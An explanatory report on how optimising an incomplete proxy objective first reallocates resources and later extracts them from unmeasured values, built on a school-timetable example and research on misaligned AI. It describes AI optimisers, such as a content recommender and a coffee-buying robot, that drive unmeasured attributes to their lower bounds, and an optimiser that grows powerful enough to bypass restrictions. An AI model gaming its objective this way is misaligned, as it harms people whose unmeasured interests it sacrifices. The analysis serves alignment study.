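# How optimising an incomplete objective first reallocates resources and then takes them from what is not measured

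## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Optimising an incomplete objective means raising a score that counts only some of the things people value. For example, an education ministry might score a primary school only on its pupils' reading and mathematics, though parents also care about music and time to play. The school week has 25 hours, and at first four of them are wasted because lessons start late, classes cross the building and back, and two teachers drill the same spellings on different days. The head teacher puts reading and mathematics side by side on the timetable, drops the duplicate drills and gives the four recovered hours to the two tested subjects. Results go up, and music and play keep all their hours. The ministry then asks for even higher results. With no wasted time left to recover, the head teacher takes hours from music and play.

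With made-up figures, the week changes like this:

| Hours a week | At the start | After better timetabling | After cuts to music and play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Mathematics | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Music | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Play | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Wasted | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The general claim is that optimising an incomplete objective typically involves a reallocation phase followed by an extraction phase. An optimiser is any person, organisation or program that changes the world to raise a score. In the reallocation phase, it raises the score by using resources better, without harming anything outside the score. Later gains, in the extraction phase, come from moving resources away from whatever the score omits.

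The score rises in both phases, so an official who sees only reading and mathematics results cannot tell whether the latest gain came from time that was being wasted or from time taken from music lessons.

Extraction need not do harm at first. If pupils had five hours of play a week and could barely read, most parents would welcome moving one of those hours to reading. Harm begins when an hour is worth more in its old use than in its new one. A head teacher cannot tell from a score that omits music and play when she has passed that point.

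### The terms

An objective is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, and the optimiser tries to make that number as large as possible. The school's objective is the ministry's formula, say the average of the reading and mathematics marks. It is a proxy objective because it stands in for something the ministry cares about more and cannot easily write down. Reading and mathematics are the measured variables, and music and play are unmeasured variables, which people value but the formula leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth calls such a formula a subset proxy. He distinguishes it from a proxy that includes everything people value but weights it crudely, and from one that tracks something people do not value in itself but expect to move together with what they do value.

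True value is how good an outcome is, counting everything people care about. For the school, that means all four subjects, each weighted by how much it really matters. Neth assumes only that some correct way of trading one feature against another exists, and he expects the full function to be too complicated for anyone to write out and use.

The resource constraint is the limit that stops all the variables from increasing together indefinitely. For the school, it is the 25-hour week, the number of teachers and how long a seven-year-old can concentrate. If hours were unlimited, leaving music out of the formula would not harm the pupils, because the head could keep adding reading without cutting music lessons.

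A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Economists usually state the idea in terms of people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the standard version, in which an arrangement is Pareto efficient if no reallocation makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Engineers apply the same test to variables instead of people, as this report does. Ending the duplicate spelling drills was a Pareto improvement because reading gained an hour and mathematics, music and play lost no time. (The example assumes that nobody valued the duplicate drills.) The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no such improvement is possible, so once the school reaches it, improving one thing makes something else worse.

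The two-phase claim depends on a narrower notion, the measured frontier. The school is on this frontier if, with music and play held at their present level, it cannot improve either reading or mathematics without making the other worse. In the table, the school reaches the frontier once it has used up the four wasted hours.

Reallocation can continue after the school reaches the measured frontier. If the ministry's formula gives mathematics twice the weight of reading, the head may still raise the score by moving an hour from reading to mathematics, without taking anything from music or play. Once the split between the two tested subjects is also the best one for the formula, any further gain with the same staff and the same week must come at the expense of an unmeasured variable.

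Any outcome on the full frontier, which covers everything people value, is also on the measured frontier, because if nothing can be improved without making something else worse, reading cannot be either. But an outcome on the measured frontier may not be on the full one. Suppose the school's piano is in a locked room and nobody has looked for the key. Finding it would improve the music lessons without harming reading or mathematics, so the school is not on the full frontier, even if it teaches the tested subjects as efficiently as possible. The two frontiers are the same when everything draws on one pool of resources and any spare minute could go to reading, so a model with a single shared budget needs only one of them.

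An outcome can lie on both frontiers without being good. A school that spends all 25 hours on excellent teaching of reading and mathematics, with no music and no play, lies on both, because an hour of music would have to come out of a tested subject. Most parents would prefer the school at the start of the table, which lay on neither. Wikipedia's article *Pareto efficiency* likewise describes efficiency as a minimal notion that implies nothing about a society's equality or overall well-being.

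### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), traces the familiar wording to Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audits of teaching in British universities. Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell had observed the effect in public policy, and Steven Kerr had described "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B".

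Goodhart's law covers more kinds of failure than the two-phase claim. It applies, for example, to a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom officials caught in 1989 after she gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. The test stopped measuring what her pupils knew, but this didn't require taking any time from music lessons. The two-phase claim concerns only failures that arise because measured and unmeasured things compete for the same resources. Unlike the law, it also includes a prediction about timing.

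The Greenville case comes from a footnote in Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which worked out how tasks compete for resources. The paper models an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent) who divides effort among several tasks. In older models with one task, pay was used to motivate the agent and share risk. With several tasks, it also affects how the agent divides attention among them. The paper mostly assumes that the agent's private cost depends only on total effort, not on how that effort is divided, so a higher reward for one task draws some attention away from the others. It also shows that a fixed wage can be the best contract when important tasks are hard to measure.

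Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced their model with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing. Both could be right at different times, because the supporters' prediction roughly fits the reallocation phase and the opponents' fits the extraction phase. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not put the two in sequence, and their model could not have done so, because its agent chooses all the efforts once. The model therefore shows how effort is divided, but not how that division develops over time.

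Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the end of such a path in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on the website Edge. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". By "unconstrained" he meant the variables that do not appear in the objective. For the school, *n* is four, *k* is two, and the extreme values are zero hours a week of music and of play.

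An hour of music adds nothing to the score, while another hour of mathematics adds at least a little, so replacing music with mathematics raises the score every time, until no music is left. Russell added that if people care about one of the unmeasured variables, the solution may be highly undesirable, and he compared it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The "often" in his remark is necessary because changing a variable that shares no resource with the measured ones does not raise the score. The remark does not address whether things get better before they get worse.

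Research on contracts helps explain why objectives are incomplete. Written contracts leave out most contingencies because the parties overlook them, courts could not enforce the terms, or drafting the terms would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that designers of AI systems are in much the same position.

An online discussion brought the Pareto frontier into this argument. John Wentworth's 2019 post *Constructing Goodhart* uses the old tale of Soviet nail factories that planners judged by the number of nails. If a factory starts with a badly chosen mould that makes giant, useless nails, a smaller mould gives more nails and better ones. If the factory is already at a Pareto optimum, it can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. A reader then suggested a geometric version with two quantities, *x* and *y*. The goal is to maximise *x* + *y*, but *x*²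 + *y*² can't exceed a fixed amount. Someone who can measure only *x* will increase *x*. A reply observed that this helps over most of the space, until *x* reaches the boundary, "and then Goodhart kicks in".

That is almost the two-phase claim. Wentworth expected most real systems to be on the frontier already, because he thought people quickly agree to any change that has no drawback. If he is right, the first phase is mostly over before anyone introduces the score.

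*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a NeurIPS 2020 paper, introduced the formal model. It represents the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes, and more of any attribute is better. Each attribute has a lower bound, and a constraint that tightens as any attribute rises prevents them from all growing together. A human gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot changes the world step by step to raise the proxy. In the paper's example of a system that recommends online content, the proxy keeps rising while true value rises, levels off and then falls.

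Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there. Their theorems do not establish the order of the two phases. They would apply equally to a head teacher who abolished music and then tidied up the timetable, and to one who tidied up the timetable first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box that raises the proxy by any route, so, as Neth stresses, the result holds only in the long run.

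The earliest explicit statement of this order seems to be in a May 2021 podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* (2021), where Hadfield-Menell explained the paper's result in terms of "two clear phases of the optimization". In the first phase, the world is relatively unoptimised, and the system can gather unused resources and put them into the features its objective includes. He thought that a flawed objective probably matters little at this stage, because the gain in efficiency is worth so much. In the second, the system reaches the limits of its resources and begins to take them from features its objective leaves out. Each further unit then adds less to the measured features, and the losses elsewhere eventually outweigh the gains.

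His example in the Imbue interview was executive pay. Companies tied chief executives' pay to the share price, largely in the 1980s, because executives gave it too little attention. The change worked, but he tentatively suggested that some of the harm stock markets now cause to third parties comes from pushing the same incentive further.

In the thesis, which he finished that summer, Hadfield-Menell listed three ingredients: an incomplete objective, resources shared by the attributes, and diminishing returns to each attribute. He illustrated them with a robot that buys and brews coffee for its owner. The robot buys from black-market growers whose methods damage the environment, to free money for better brewing equipment. The owner gets slightly better coffee, but the damage outweighs the improvement.

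None of the three ingredients determines where the process starts. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell described the two phases as an intuitive picture of the result, and that picture starts with a world that still has resources to spare.

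## How a limited budget produces the two phases

A fixed budget is enough to produce both phases, as a small invented example shows. A specialist music school has 100 units of teaching time a week and gives 4 to reading, 36 to mathematics and 60 to music. Each subject is worth the square root of the units it gets, so reading is worth 2 and mathematics is worth 6. True value is the sum over all three subjects, but the ministry's proxy objective includes only reading and mathematics.

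The square root builds in diminishing returns. A subject's first unit of teaching is worth 1, while its hundredth adds only 0.05.

At the start, the proxy is 8.00 and true value is 15.75. Unlike the school in the earlier example, this one has no idle hours. Its only inefficiency under the ministry's formula is the lopsided split between reading and mathematics.

### Reallocation

Suppose first that the head teacher leaves music alone, so she has 40 units to divide between the two tested subjects. For a subject that already has *x* units, one more unit adds about 1/(2√*x*) to the score, which is the slope of the square root at that point. This is 0.25 for reading and 0.083 for mathematics, so moving a unit from mathematics to reading raises the score.

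The first such move adds 0.15 to the score. Each later one adds less, because reading's rate falls as its hours grow and mathematics' rate rises as its hours shrink. The sixteenth move adds 0.003 and brings both subjects to 20 units, where their rates are equal at 0.112. Moving more time between them would lower the score. The school is now on the measured frontier, at the point that scores highest under the ministry's formula. The proxy is 8.94 and the true value is 16.69.

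The same reasoning works for any number of measured variables. If one of them yields more proxy per unit of resource than another, the optimiser can gain by shifting resources towards it. At the optimum, therefore, every measured variable that receives resources must yield the same amount per unit. (A variable whose first unit yields less than that gets nothing.) In symbols, if *P* is the proxy and *C* is the total resource used, then for each such measured variable *x*ⱼ

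(∂*P*/∂*x*ⱼ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*x*ⱼ) = λ

where λ, the common rate, is called a Lagrange multiplier. In the school a unit of time always costs one unit, so the second term is 1 and λ is 0.112.

During this phase the proxy and true value both rose by 0.94. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the two changes are always equal when the unmeasured variables stay fixed and the measured ones contribute to the proxy exactly as they do to true value. Here, with music fixed, the two functions differ only by a constant, so they change by the same amount. The guarantee would not hold for a proxy with the wrong weights for reading and mathematics, even if the head left music unchanged.

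During this phase, an official who compared the ministry's score with the pupils' real welfare would conclude that the score was an excellent guide. A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* pointed out that a proxy needs such a phase to look good in the first place. People can usually see that more of one good thing is an improvement if everything else stays constant, but everything else can stay constant only while there are resources to spare.

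### The price of one more unit

The multiplier λ also measures about how much the best possible score would rise with one more unit of budget. With 40 units for the tested subjects, that score is 8.94. With 41 units, the head would give each subject 20.5 and score 9.06. The gain is about 0.11, which matches the common rate λ.

The university lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* prove that, for smooth functions, the gain per extra unit of budget equals the rate of return that all uses share at the optimum. An extra unit yields something wherever the optimiser puts it, and it may also change the best way to divide the other units. But when every use already has the same rate of return, a slight change in the division gains nothing to first order, so only the extra unit's own yield remains.

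Economists call λ a shadow price. In the notes' example, a firm makes several goods from several raw materials, and the shadow price of a material is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it. Likewise, the head teacher would give up anything less than 0.11 points of score to get a forty-first unit of teaching time.

She can get one from music at no cost in score at all, because music has no weight in the formula.

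Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that unmeasured attributes end at their lower bounds uses this exchange. Suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some unmeasured attribute is still above its lower bound. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources, because every attribute uses some. The robot can then raise a measured attribute slightly and get a higher proxy score, so the state was not final. The argument does not involve true value, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Lowering the unmeasured attributes to their bounds always lets the robot raise its proxy score, but it may or may not leave people worse off.

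Diminishing returns in the tested subjects weaken the incentive to take time from music but do not remove it. As the head moves music's hours to reading and mathematics, λ falls from 0.112 to 0.071, its value when each tested subject has 50 units. It would fall to zero only if extra teaching stopped raising the score. For example, if the ministry gave no credit for more than 20 units of either tested subject, the head would gain nothing by taking music's time once she reached the measured frontier.

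A shadow price can also be zero because a resource is plentiful. The firm in the lecture notes has a separate multiplier for each raw material, and the multiplier is zero for any material left over at the optimum. Lessons at the school likewise need both rooms and teachers. If half the classrooms are empty, the head gains nothing by taking the music room, and only music's teaching time is at risk. The risk to an unmeasured variable therefore depends on how much it uses of the resources that limit the measured variables.

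### Sensitivity and the turning point

Finding the point where people start to lose from this exchange takes a quantity that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, an attribute's marginal true value divided by its marginal resource cost:

sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) ÷ (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

Here *U* is true value, *s*ᵢ is the level of attribute *i*, and *C* is again the resource used. This is the formula for λ with true value in place of the proxy, and it also applies to unmeasured attributes. Sensitivity is roughly how much people currently care about putting a little more resource into the attribute. For each of the school's three subjects, sensitivity is 1/(2√*x*).

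An attribute's sensitivity can fall as the attribute grows, either because each further increase is worth less to people or because it takes more resources to produce. The school example can be described either way, and the sensitivities are the same. Either *x* units of teaching are worth √*x*, or each unit of learning is worth the same but a level *s* of learning takes *s*² units of teaching.

In this second form, the school is a three-variable version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's online recommendation example. Their system has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

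Moving a small amount of resource from an unmeasured variable to a measured one changes true value by

amount moved × (sensitivity of the measured variable − sensitivity of the unmeasured one).

At the measured frontier, the tested subjects have a sensitivity of 0.112 and music has 0.065, so the first unit the head moves from music to the tested subjects raises true value by about 0.047.

The nail factory in *Constructing Goodhart* could be in the same position. If it is at a Pareto optimum but makes its nails better than they need to be, pressure to produce more will make the nails worse in some respect, but the factory's output may become more valuable overall.

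As music loses time, its sensitivity rises and that of the tested subjects falls. All three sensitivities equal 0.087 when each subject has a third of the time. True value is then 17.32, the highest that 100 units can give. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general version: if true value has no increasing returns and costs rise at least proportionally (*U* is concave and *C* convex), a state that uses the whole budget and gives every attribute the same sensitivity is the best possible. At the measured frontier, the head had equalised sensitivity across only the two tested subjects, while the best state for the pupils equalises it across all three.

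Beyond equal thirds, each unit taken from music costs the pupils more than it brings them. The proxy goes on rising.

| Reading | Mathematics | Music | Proxy | True value | Sensitivity of tested subjects | Sensitivity of music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 60 | 8.00 | 15.75 | 0.250 and 0.083 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 8.94 | 16.69 | 0.112 | 0.065 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 11.55 | 17.32 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
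| 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.65 | 17.12 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| 48.3 | 48.3 | 3.4 | 13.90 | 15.75 | 0.072 | 0.271 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 0.071 | no limit |

The second row is where extraction becomes the only source of further gain, and the third is where it starts to do harm. (The table puts reallocation first because the example held music fixed until then; whether a real optimiser would wait is a separate question.)

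The distance between the two points depends on how well supplied the unmeasured variable is when the optimiser reaches the frontier. If the school had started with 16 units of reading, 64 of mathematics and 20 of music, reallocation would have led to 40, 40 and 20. Music would then already be the more sensitive subject, so taking even one unit from it would do harm.

The calculation also assumes that every unit taken from music becomes a full unit of reading or mathematics. If half of it went on retraining music teachers instead, each unit taken from music at the frontier would add only about 0.056 to reading and mathematics, while the pupils would lose 0.065. Even in the school with plenty of music, taking the first unit would then do harm. The head would still take it, because her score counts the gain in reading and mathematics but not the loss of music.

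Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same assumption when they give conditions under which a proxy is safe for small steps. If the proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and gives them the same value people do, and the robot wastes nothing it takes, then any small enough step that raises the proxy also raises true value. Without the condition on waste, they can guarantee nothing. In their worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once.

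*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a geometric account of the same shift between phases. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does, and the paper represents each possible policy, or way of behaving, as a point in a space where total reward is a linear function. Only some points are achievable. From a point well inside the achievable region, the fastest way to increase the proxy reward is to move straight in the proxy's direction. The paper argues that this step does not sacrifice true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most 90 degrees. If the program keeps going, later steps may sacrifice true reward.

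The paper's model is broader than the school example because its proxy need not leave anything out, but the angle test works for both. If the head had spare time, she would raise the ministry's score fastest by adding reading and mathematics, and this direction is always within 90 degrees of the one that improves true value fastest. Once the budget is full, she can give the tested subjects more time only by taking it from music. Suppose the two tested subjects start with equal hours, and compare the permitted change that raises the score fastest with the direction that improves true value fastest. The angle between them is below 90 degrees while an extra hour adds more true value in a tested subject than in music. It is exactly 90 degrees when each subject has a third of the time, and larger once music has less than a third.

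### How the damage builds up

The head takes 60 units from music in the extraction phase. Taking the first 27 or so raises true value by 0.63, and taking the remaining 33 lowers it by 3.18. Most of that loss comes near the end, since cutting music from 33 units to 20 lowers true value by only 0.20. True value falls back to its level at the measured frontier when music has about 11.4 units left, and to its starting level when music has about 3.4.

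Slightly more than half of the fall from the peak comes from those last 3.4 units. The final unit alone leaves the pupils 0.93 worse off and adds 0.07 to the score. A subject with hardly any time left is very sensitive to further cuts because the slope of a square root grows without limit near zero.

For most of the extraction phase, the pupils would still be better off than they were at the start. A parent would notice the decline earlier by comparing the school with how it was the previous term, but the difference would at first seem very slight.

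The proxy rises by 6.14 in total, and about 85 per cent of that rise comes from extraction. If officials judge the head by how far she raises the score, most of her success comes while music is shrinking.

### If returns do not diminish

These results depend on the square root. If each subject were worth exactly the number of units it received, true value would be 100 however the head divided the week, and taking every unit from music would do no harm. If a unit of music were worth 2 and a unit of the other subjects 1, true value would start at 160 and fall by 1 with every unit taken, down to 100, with no initial improvement or late collapse. The rise followed by an accelerating fall comes from diminishing returns, but the incentive to take from music exists in every version.

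The post *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that diminishing returns are much of the reason people fear extreme outcomes. It describes a robot that doesn't know which of two reward functions is right. One rewards each turn the robot spends on a square at the left, and the other rewards each turn on a square at the right. If the reward per turn is constant, the best plan is to go to the square that is more likely to count and stay there forever. The post defends this plan as reasonable, given that the robot can't learn more. If the reward diminishes even mildly with each turn, the best plan is to keep returning to both squares.

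The robot moderates its behaviour because its objective includes both reward functions. The ministry's formula, by contrast, leaves out music. Because music has diminishing returns, each lesson cut does more harm than the last, but the formula doesn't count that harm, so extraction remains just as attractive to the head.

The post also connects tolerance for error with the shape of the Pareto boundary. Small errors near the middle have small effects if the boundary is rounded, but can move the outcome to one end if it is flat. The school's boundary is rounded when we measure each subject by its value to the pupils, which is why taking 13 units too many from music does them so little harm. But the head keeps moving along the boundary to its edge, so her error does not stay small.

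### When the loss has no floor

With square roots, the most harm the head can do to music is to reduce its value to zero. That seems about right for a subject children can live without, but not for food or sleep, where having none is far worse than just losing the benefit. A logarithm fits these better because it falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero.

Here is the same budget with each variable worth the natural logarithm of its units. The third variable, still unmeasured, is now something essential.

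| First measured variable | Second measured variable | Unmeasured variable | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 60 | 4.97 | 9.06 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 5.99 | 10.09 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 7.01 | 10.52 |
| 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 7.80 | 7.80 |
| almost 50 | almost 50 | 0.01 | 7.82 | 3.22 |
| almost 50 | almost 50 | 0.0001 | 7.82 | −1.39 |

The early stages are much the same as before. Reallocation raises the proxy and true value by the same amount. True value again peaks at equal thirds and returns to its starting level when the unmeasured variable has about 3.7 units left.

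Towards the end, by contrast, once the unmeasured variable has fallen to one unit, the proxy can rise by only another 0.02 in total. Yet each further tenfold cut in the unmeasured variable lowers true value by about 2.3, and there is no limit to the number of such cuts. An optimiser that accepts any improvement, however small, will keep making them.

In practice, something usually stops the unmeasured feature from falling indefinitely. Neth gives an example in which true value is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty, but the proxy counts only happiness. A feature at level *x* uses 2 to the power *x* units of a 20-unit budget, and neither feature can go below zero. This is a logarithmic budget in another form, since each feature's level is the base-2 logarithm of the units it uses. The lower limit of zero means that each feature must have at least one unit.

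Suppose that happiness and beauty both start at 2, so true value is 4 and the world uses only 8 of its 20 units. The optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings true value to 6. To raise happiness further, it has to cut beauty. It cuts beauty to zero, but this frees only three units, so happiness rises only to about 4.25 and true value falls to the same figure. This extraction removes most of the true value gained in the earlier phase. True value falls from the first cut because beauty was the scarcer feature when the budget ran out.

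The world is still slightly better off than at the start. Neth attributes this to the optimiser having to stop because beauty cannot go any lower. If both features had started at 3, with a true value of 6, the optimiser would have finished at the same point, and the world would have been clearly worse off than with no optimisation.

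## Whether the phases really come in this order

According to the two-phase claim, an optimiser leaves the unmeasured variables alone until it reaches the best point of the measured frontier, and once there it can raise its score further only by taking resources from something unmeasured. Only the second part, about the frontier, follows from the definitions.

Once the head of the music school has reached the best split of the tested subjects' time, with 20 units each, any further gain must come from music's time, assuming that more music never helps anyone to read. With several unmeasured variables, at least one must fall, but the others need not. For example, the head can cut music and leave play unchanged. *Constructing Goodhart* therefore overstates the harm when it concludes that pushing a proxy from a Pareto optimum will harm "all the other objectives".

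None of this limits what the head does before she reaches the frontier.

### Extraction from the first move

At the start the school gives 4 units to reading, 36 to mathematics and 60 to music. Moving time from mathematics to reading raises the score at a rate of 0.17 per unit, because reading gains 0.25 and mathematics loses 0.08. Moving time from music to reading raises it by the full 0.25, because the formula doesn't count music's loss. (A whole unit gains slightly less, 0.15 and 0.24, since the rates change during the move.)

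A head who always makes the transfer that raises the measured score most will therefore take time from music first. She gives it to reading until reading has 36 units, then to reading and mathematics together until music has none left. Mathematics never loses any time, so there is no reallocation phase.

Many optimisers adjust everything at once instead of picking one transfer at a time. Steepest ascent changes all the variables in the proportions that raise the score fastest for a step of a given size. When the total number of hours is fixed, the head can find these proportions by subtracting the average of the three rates, 0.111, from each rate. Reading then gains 0.139, mathematics loses 0.028 and music loses 0.111, four times as much as mathematics. By the time reading has about nine units, music has lost 4.4 units and mathematics less than half a unit. From then on, mathematics grows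 too.

Even the factor of four depends on how we measure the size of a step. The school can also be described by levels of learning, where a level *s* takes *s*² units of teaching, the form used in the recommendation example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If we measure steps in learning, the order is close to the reverse of the one claimed. Steepest ascent raises both tested subjects from the start, at first taking teaching time only from music. Time begins to move from mathematics to reading only when music has about nine of its 60 units left.

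At first this does the pupils no harm. Music is the best-supplied subject, and another unit of it is worth 0.065 to them, against 0.083 for mathematics, so they are better off if the head takes the first unit from music. If she keeps making the most profitable transfer, true value rises from 15.75 to 17.31, just below the maximum of 17.32, when reading and music have 32 units each. True value then falls with further transfers.

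So true value can rise and then fall without any reallocation, and a curve of that shape is weak evidence that reallocation came first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example has such a curve. Their imagined system starts with a chronological or random ranking, in which community well-being and content diversity are already high. Some of the early gain could easily come from reducing well-being and diversity.

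### What restores the order

In the Imbue interview, Hadfield-Menell describes the first phase as including both gathering unused resources and moving resources between the features that the objective counts. These differ because the head loses some score when she takes an hour from mathematics but none when she uses an idle hour.

In the ordinary school with four wasted hours a week, moving an hour to reading raises the score by the same amount whether the hour was wasted or spent on music, because the score doesn't measure music. But using a wasted hour takes one change, and using a music hour takes two, since the head has to cut a lesson before she can add one. While some hours are still idle, the cut alone doesn't raise the score. Steepest ascent from this start therefore adds reading and mathematics and leaves music unchanged.

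Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get the same result from their definition of an efficient robot. The definition excludes a state if the robot could score at least as well in another state that is nearer the starting point in some attribute and no further from it in any. If the robot had cut music while some resources were unused, it could restore a little music without lowering its score and be nearer the start, so the definition excludes that cut. The definition doesn't protect music once the budget is fully used, so if that is true at the start, the robot may take resources from music from the first step. Their efficient recommender may still reduce diversity or well-being if it does so to increase revenue or engagement.

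The phases come in this order only if idle resources are also easy to find. Someone has to compare lesson plans to discover that two teachers drill the same spellings, whereas cancelling a music lesson takes one email. A head who needs better results by the spring might well cancel the music lesson first and deal with the duplicated spelling practice later or not at all.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a geometric account in which an early gain in true reward is guaranteed only if the program starts inside the achievable region. The program's path may reach many boundaries and turns at each one, so true reward can keep rising after one turn and fall after the next. A school with separate limits on teachers, rooms and hours could also go through several stages.

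In the paper's experiments in small simulated environments, true reward rose and later dropped in 19.3 per cent of cases. Each proxy blended the true reward with another random reward, so the experiments do not directly test what happens when an objective omits something. A drop in true reward also does not show where the program's earlier gains came from.

An optimiser also has to reallocate first if it can't take from the unmeasured variables. The law might guarantee 60 units of music, or the music teachers might be unable to teach anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that the proxy and true value rise together assumes a restriction of this kind. But if the restriction is permanent, only the reallocation phase occurs. For extraction to come second, the restriction has to hold at first and fail later, as when the music teachers' contracts run out in the summer or the optimiser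 becomes powerful enough to bypass it.

### Losses in transfer

Barriers are often partial. Suppose half of every unit that the head takes from music is spent on retraining the music teachers, while time moves between reading and mathematics without loss. At the start, a unit from music now adds only about 0.125 to the score, while a unit from mathematics still adds about 0.17, so she begins by reallocating time from mathematics to reading.

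The phases overlap, because the head starts extracting time from music while worthwhile reallocation is still available. As reading catches up, moving time to it from mathematics gains less, and at 8 units of reading and 32 of mathematics, music becomes as good a source as mathematics. At that point she has made four of the sixteen moves that would have taken her to the measured frontier, and mathematics still has four times as many hours as reading. From there on music is the better source, and she closes the rest of the gap with time taken from it.

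In general, if a share *ℓ* of each unit taken from music is lost, music becomes the better source once mathematics' rate of return exceeds *ℓ* times reading's. With square-root returns, this happens once the ratio of reading's hours to mathematics' hours exceeds *ℓ*².

| Share of each music unit lost | Reading and mathematics when extraction starts | Share of the possible reallocation gain made by then |
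|---|---|---|
| One third or less | 4 and 36 | None |
| Half | 8 and 32 | 51% |
| Three quarters | 14.4 and 25.6 | 90% |
| Nine tenths | 17.9 and 22.1 | 99% |
| All | Extraction never starts | 100% |

The phases come strictly in this order only in the last row, where there is no second phase, but the order is a good approximation when the losses are heavy. If three quarters of each unit is lost, the head makes nine tenths of the gain from reallocation before she takes anything from music.

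Taking from music early matters more when resources are lost in transfer. Without losses, the head who took only from music still brought the pupils to within 0.01 of the best possible outcome before their outcome declined. When half of each unit is lost, true value peaks at about 16.3, with music down to about 51 units, compared with 16.7 if she had finished reallocating and then stopped.

The order depends on how much more of each unit the head wastes when moving time from music to reading than when moving it from mathematics. If retraining a mathematics teacher to teach reading also wasted half of each unit, a unit taken from mathematics would add only 0.04 to the score, and she would again take time from music first.

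### Where real systems start

How much of this matters in practice depends on how much slack remains in a system when someone introduces a score. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that there is usually very little.

In the post, Wentworth asks why maximising a proxy should do any harm. If a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, the best policy is still to maximise it. Wentworth therefore looks for structure that noise lacks, and finds it in the network of causes linking a nail factory's inputs to the economic value of its nails. That value depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength. Adding a machine affects only the number, so the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy. The shape of the mould affects both number and size, so the number of nails can be a misleading guide to which mould to use.

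If someone set all the inputs at random, the mould would be as likely to be too big as too small. A change that produced more nails would then be as likely to improve their other qualities as to damage them, so Wentworth expects no harmful effect, "at least not right away". This is weaker than claiming that the unmeasured variables stay where they are, because they may move a good deal in either direction, and the improvements and damage cancel out only on average over many random starts.

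Real factories don't start in a random state, because people have already made the changes that have no drawback. Only contested changes remain, such as those that the sales department and quality assurance disagree about. The factory is therefore at a Pareto optimum, though not necessarily a good one.

If that is right, no idle resources remain, and they were the clearest reason to expect reallocation to come first. The music school is already in this position, since it wastes nothing and can improve one subject only by taking time from another. The head can still gain by moving time from mathematics to reading, but she has no reason to do that before taking time from music.

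The geometric example in the replies to the post has one version for each kind of start. The reader who proposed it required *x*² + *y*² to equal exactly 2 and began at the best point, where *x* and *y* are both 1. Maximising *x* alone then raises *x* to about 1.41 and reduces *y* to zero, so *x* + *y* falls from 2 to 1.41 without rising first. Maximising *x* improves things at first only in a later version, in which a reply allowed *x*² + *y*² to be less than its limit.

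A proxy can look good even without spare resources, though one commenter thought it needed them. The music school has none, but its score and its pupils' welfare rise together for a long time because reading started with far too few hours. A ministry could reasonably take this joint rise as proof that it had chosen a good measure.

Another reader proposed overfitting as a simpler case of Goodhart's law. A model trained too hard on its examples does badly on new ones, and the reader assumed that the model had started near a Pareto optimum. The reply was "pareto optimal with respect to what?", since the term means little without a list of objectives.

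Wentworth's own premise, that the easy improvements have already been made, is also open to question. He gives a plausible explanation for it but no data. Managers make the easy improvements in figures they already watch, but a ministry that tests reading for the first time may find many easy gains because nobody was looking for them before. His argument is therefore strongest when a new score rewards something people have tracked for years.

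### Mutual gains and a moving frontier

JustinShovelain (2020) gives an argument for the usual order in *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*. (Moloch is a nickname for failures of coordination that leave everyone worse off.) Far from the frontier, many of the available changes improve every criterion at once, but few do near it and none do on it. JustinShovelain therefore expects a system to improve on all its criteria until it reaches the frontier, and then to "skate" along it until one criterion wins or the pressures balance.

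Its example is a job negotiation that goes well. The employer and the applicant first look for terms that suit them both. When these run out, they are left with matters such as salary, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

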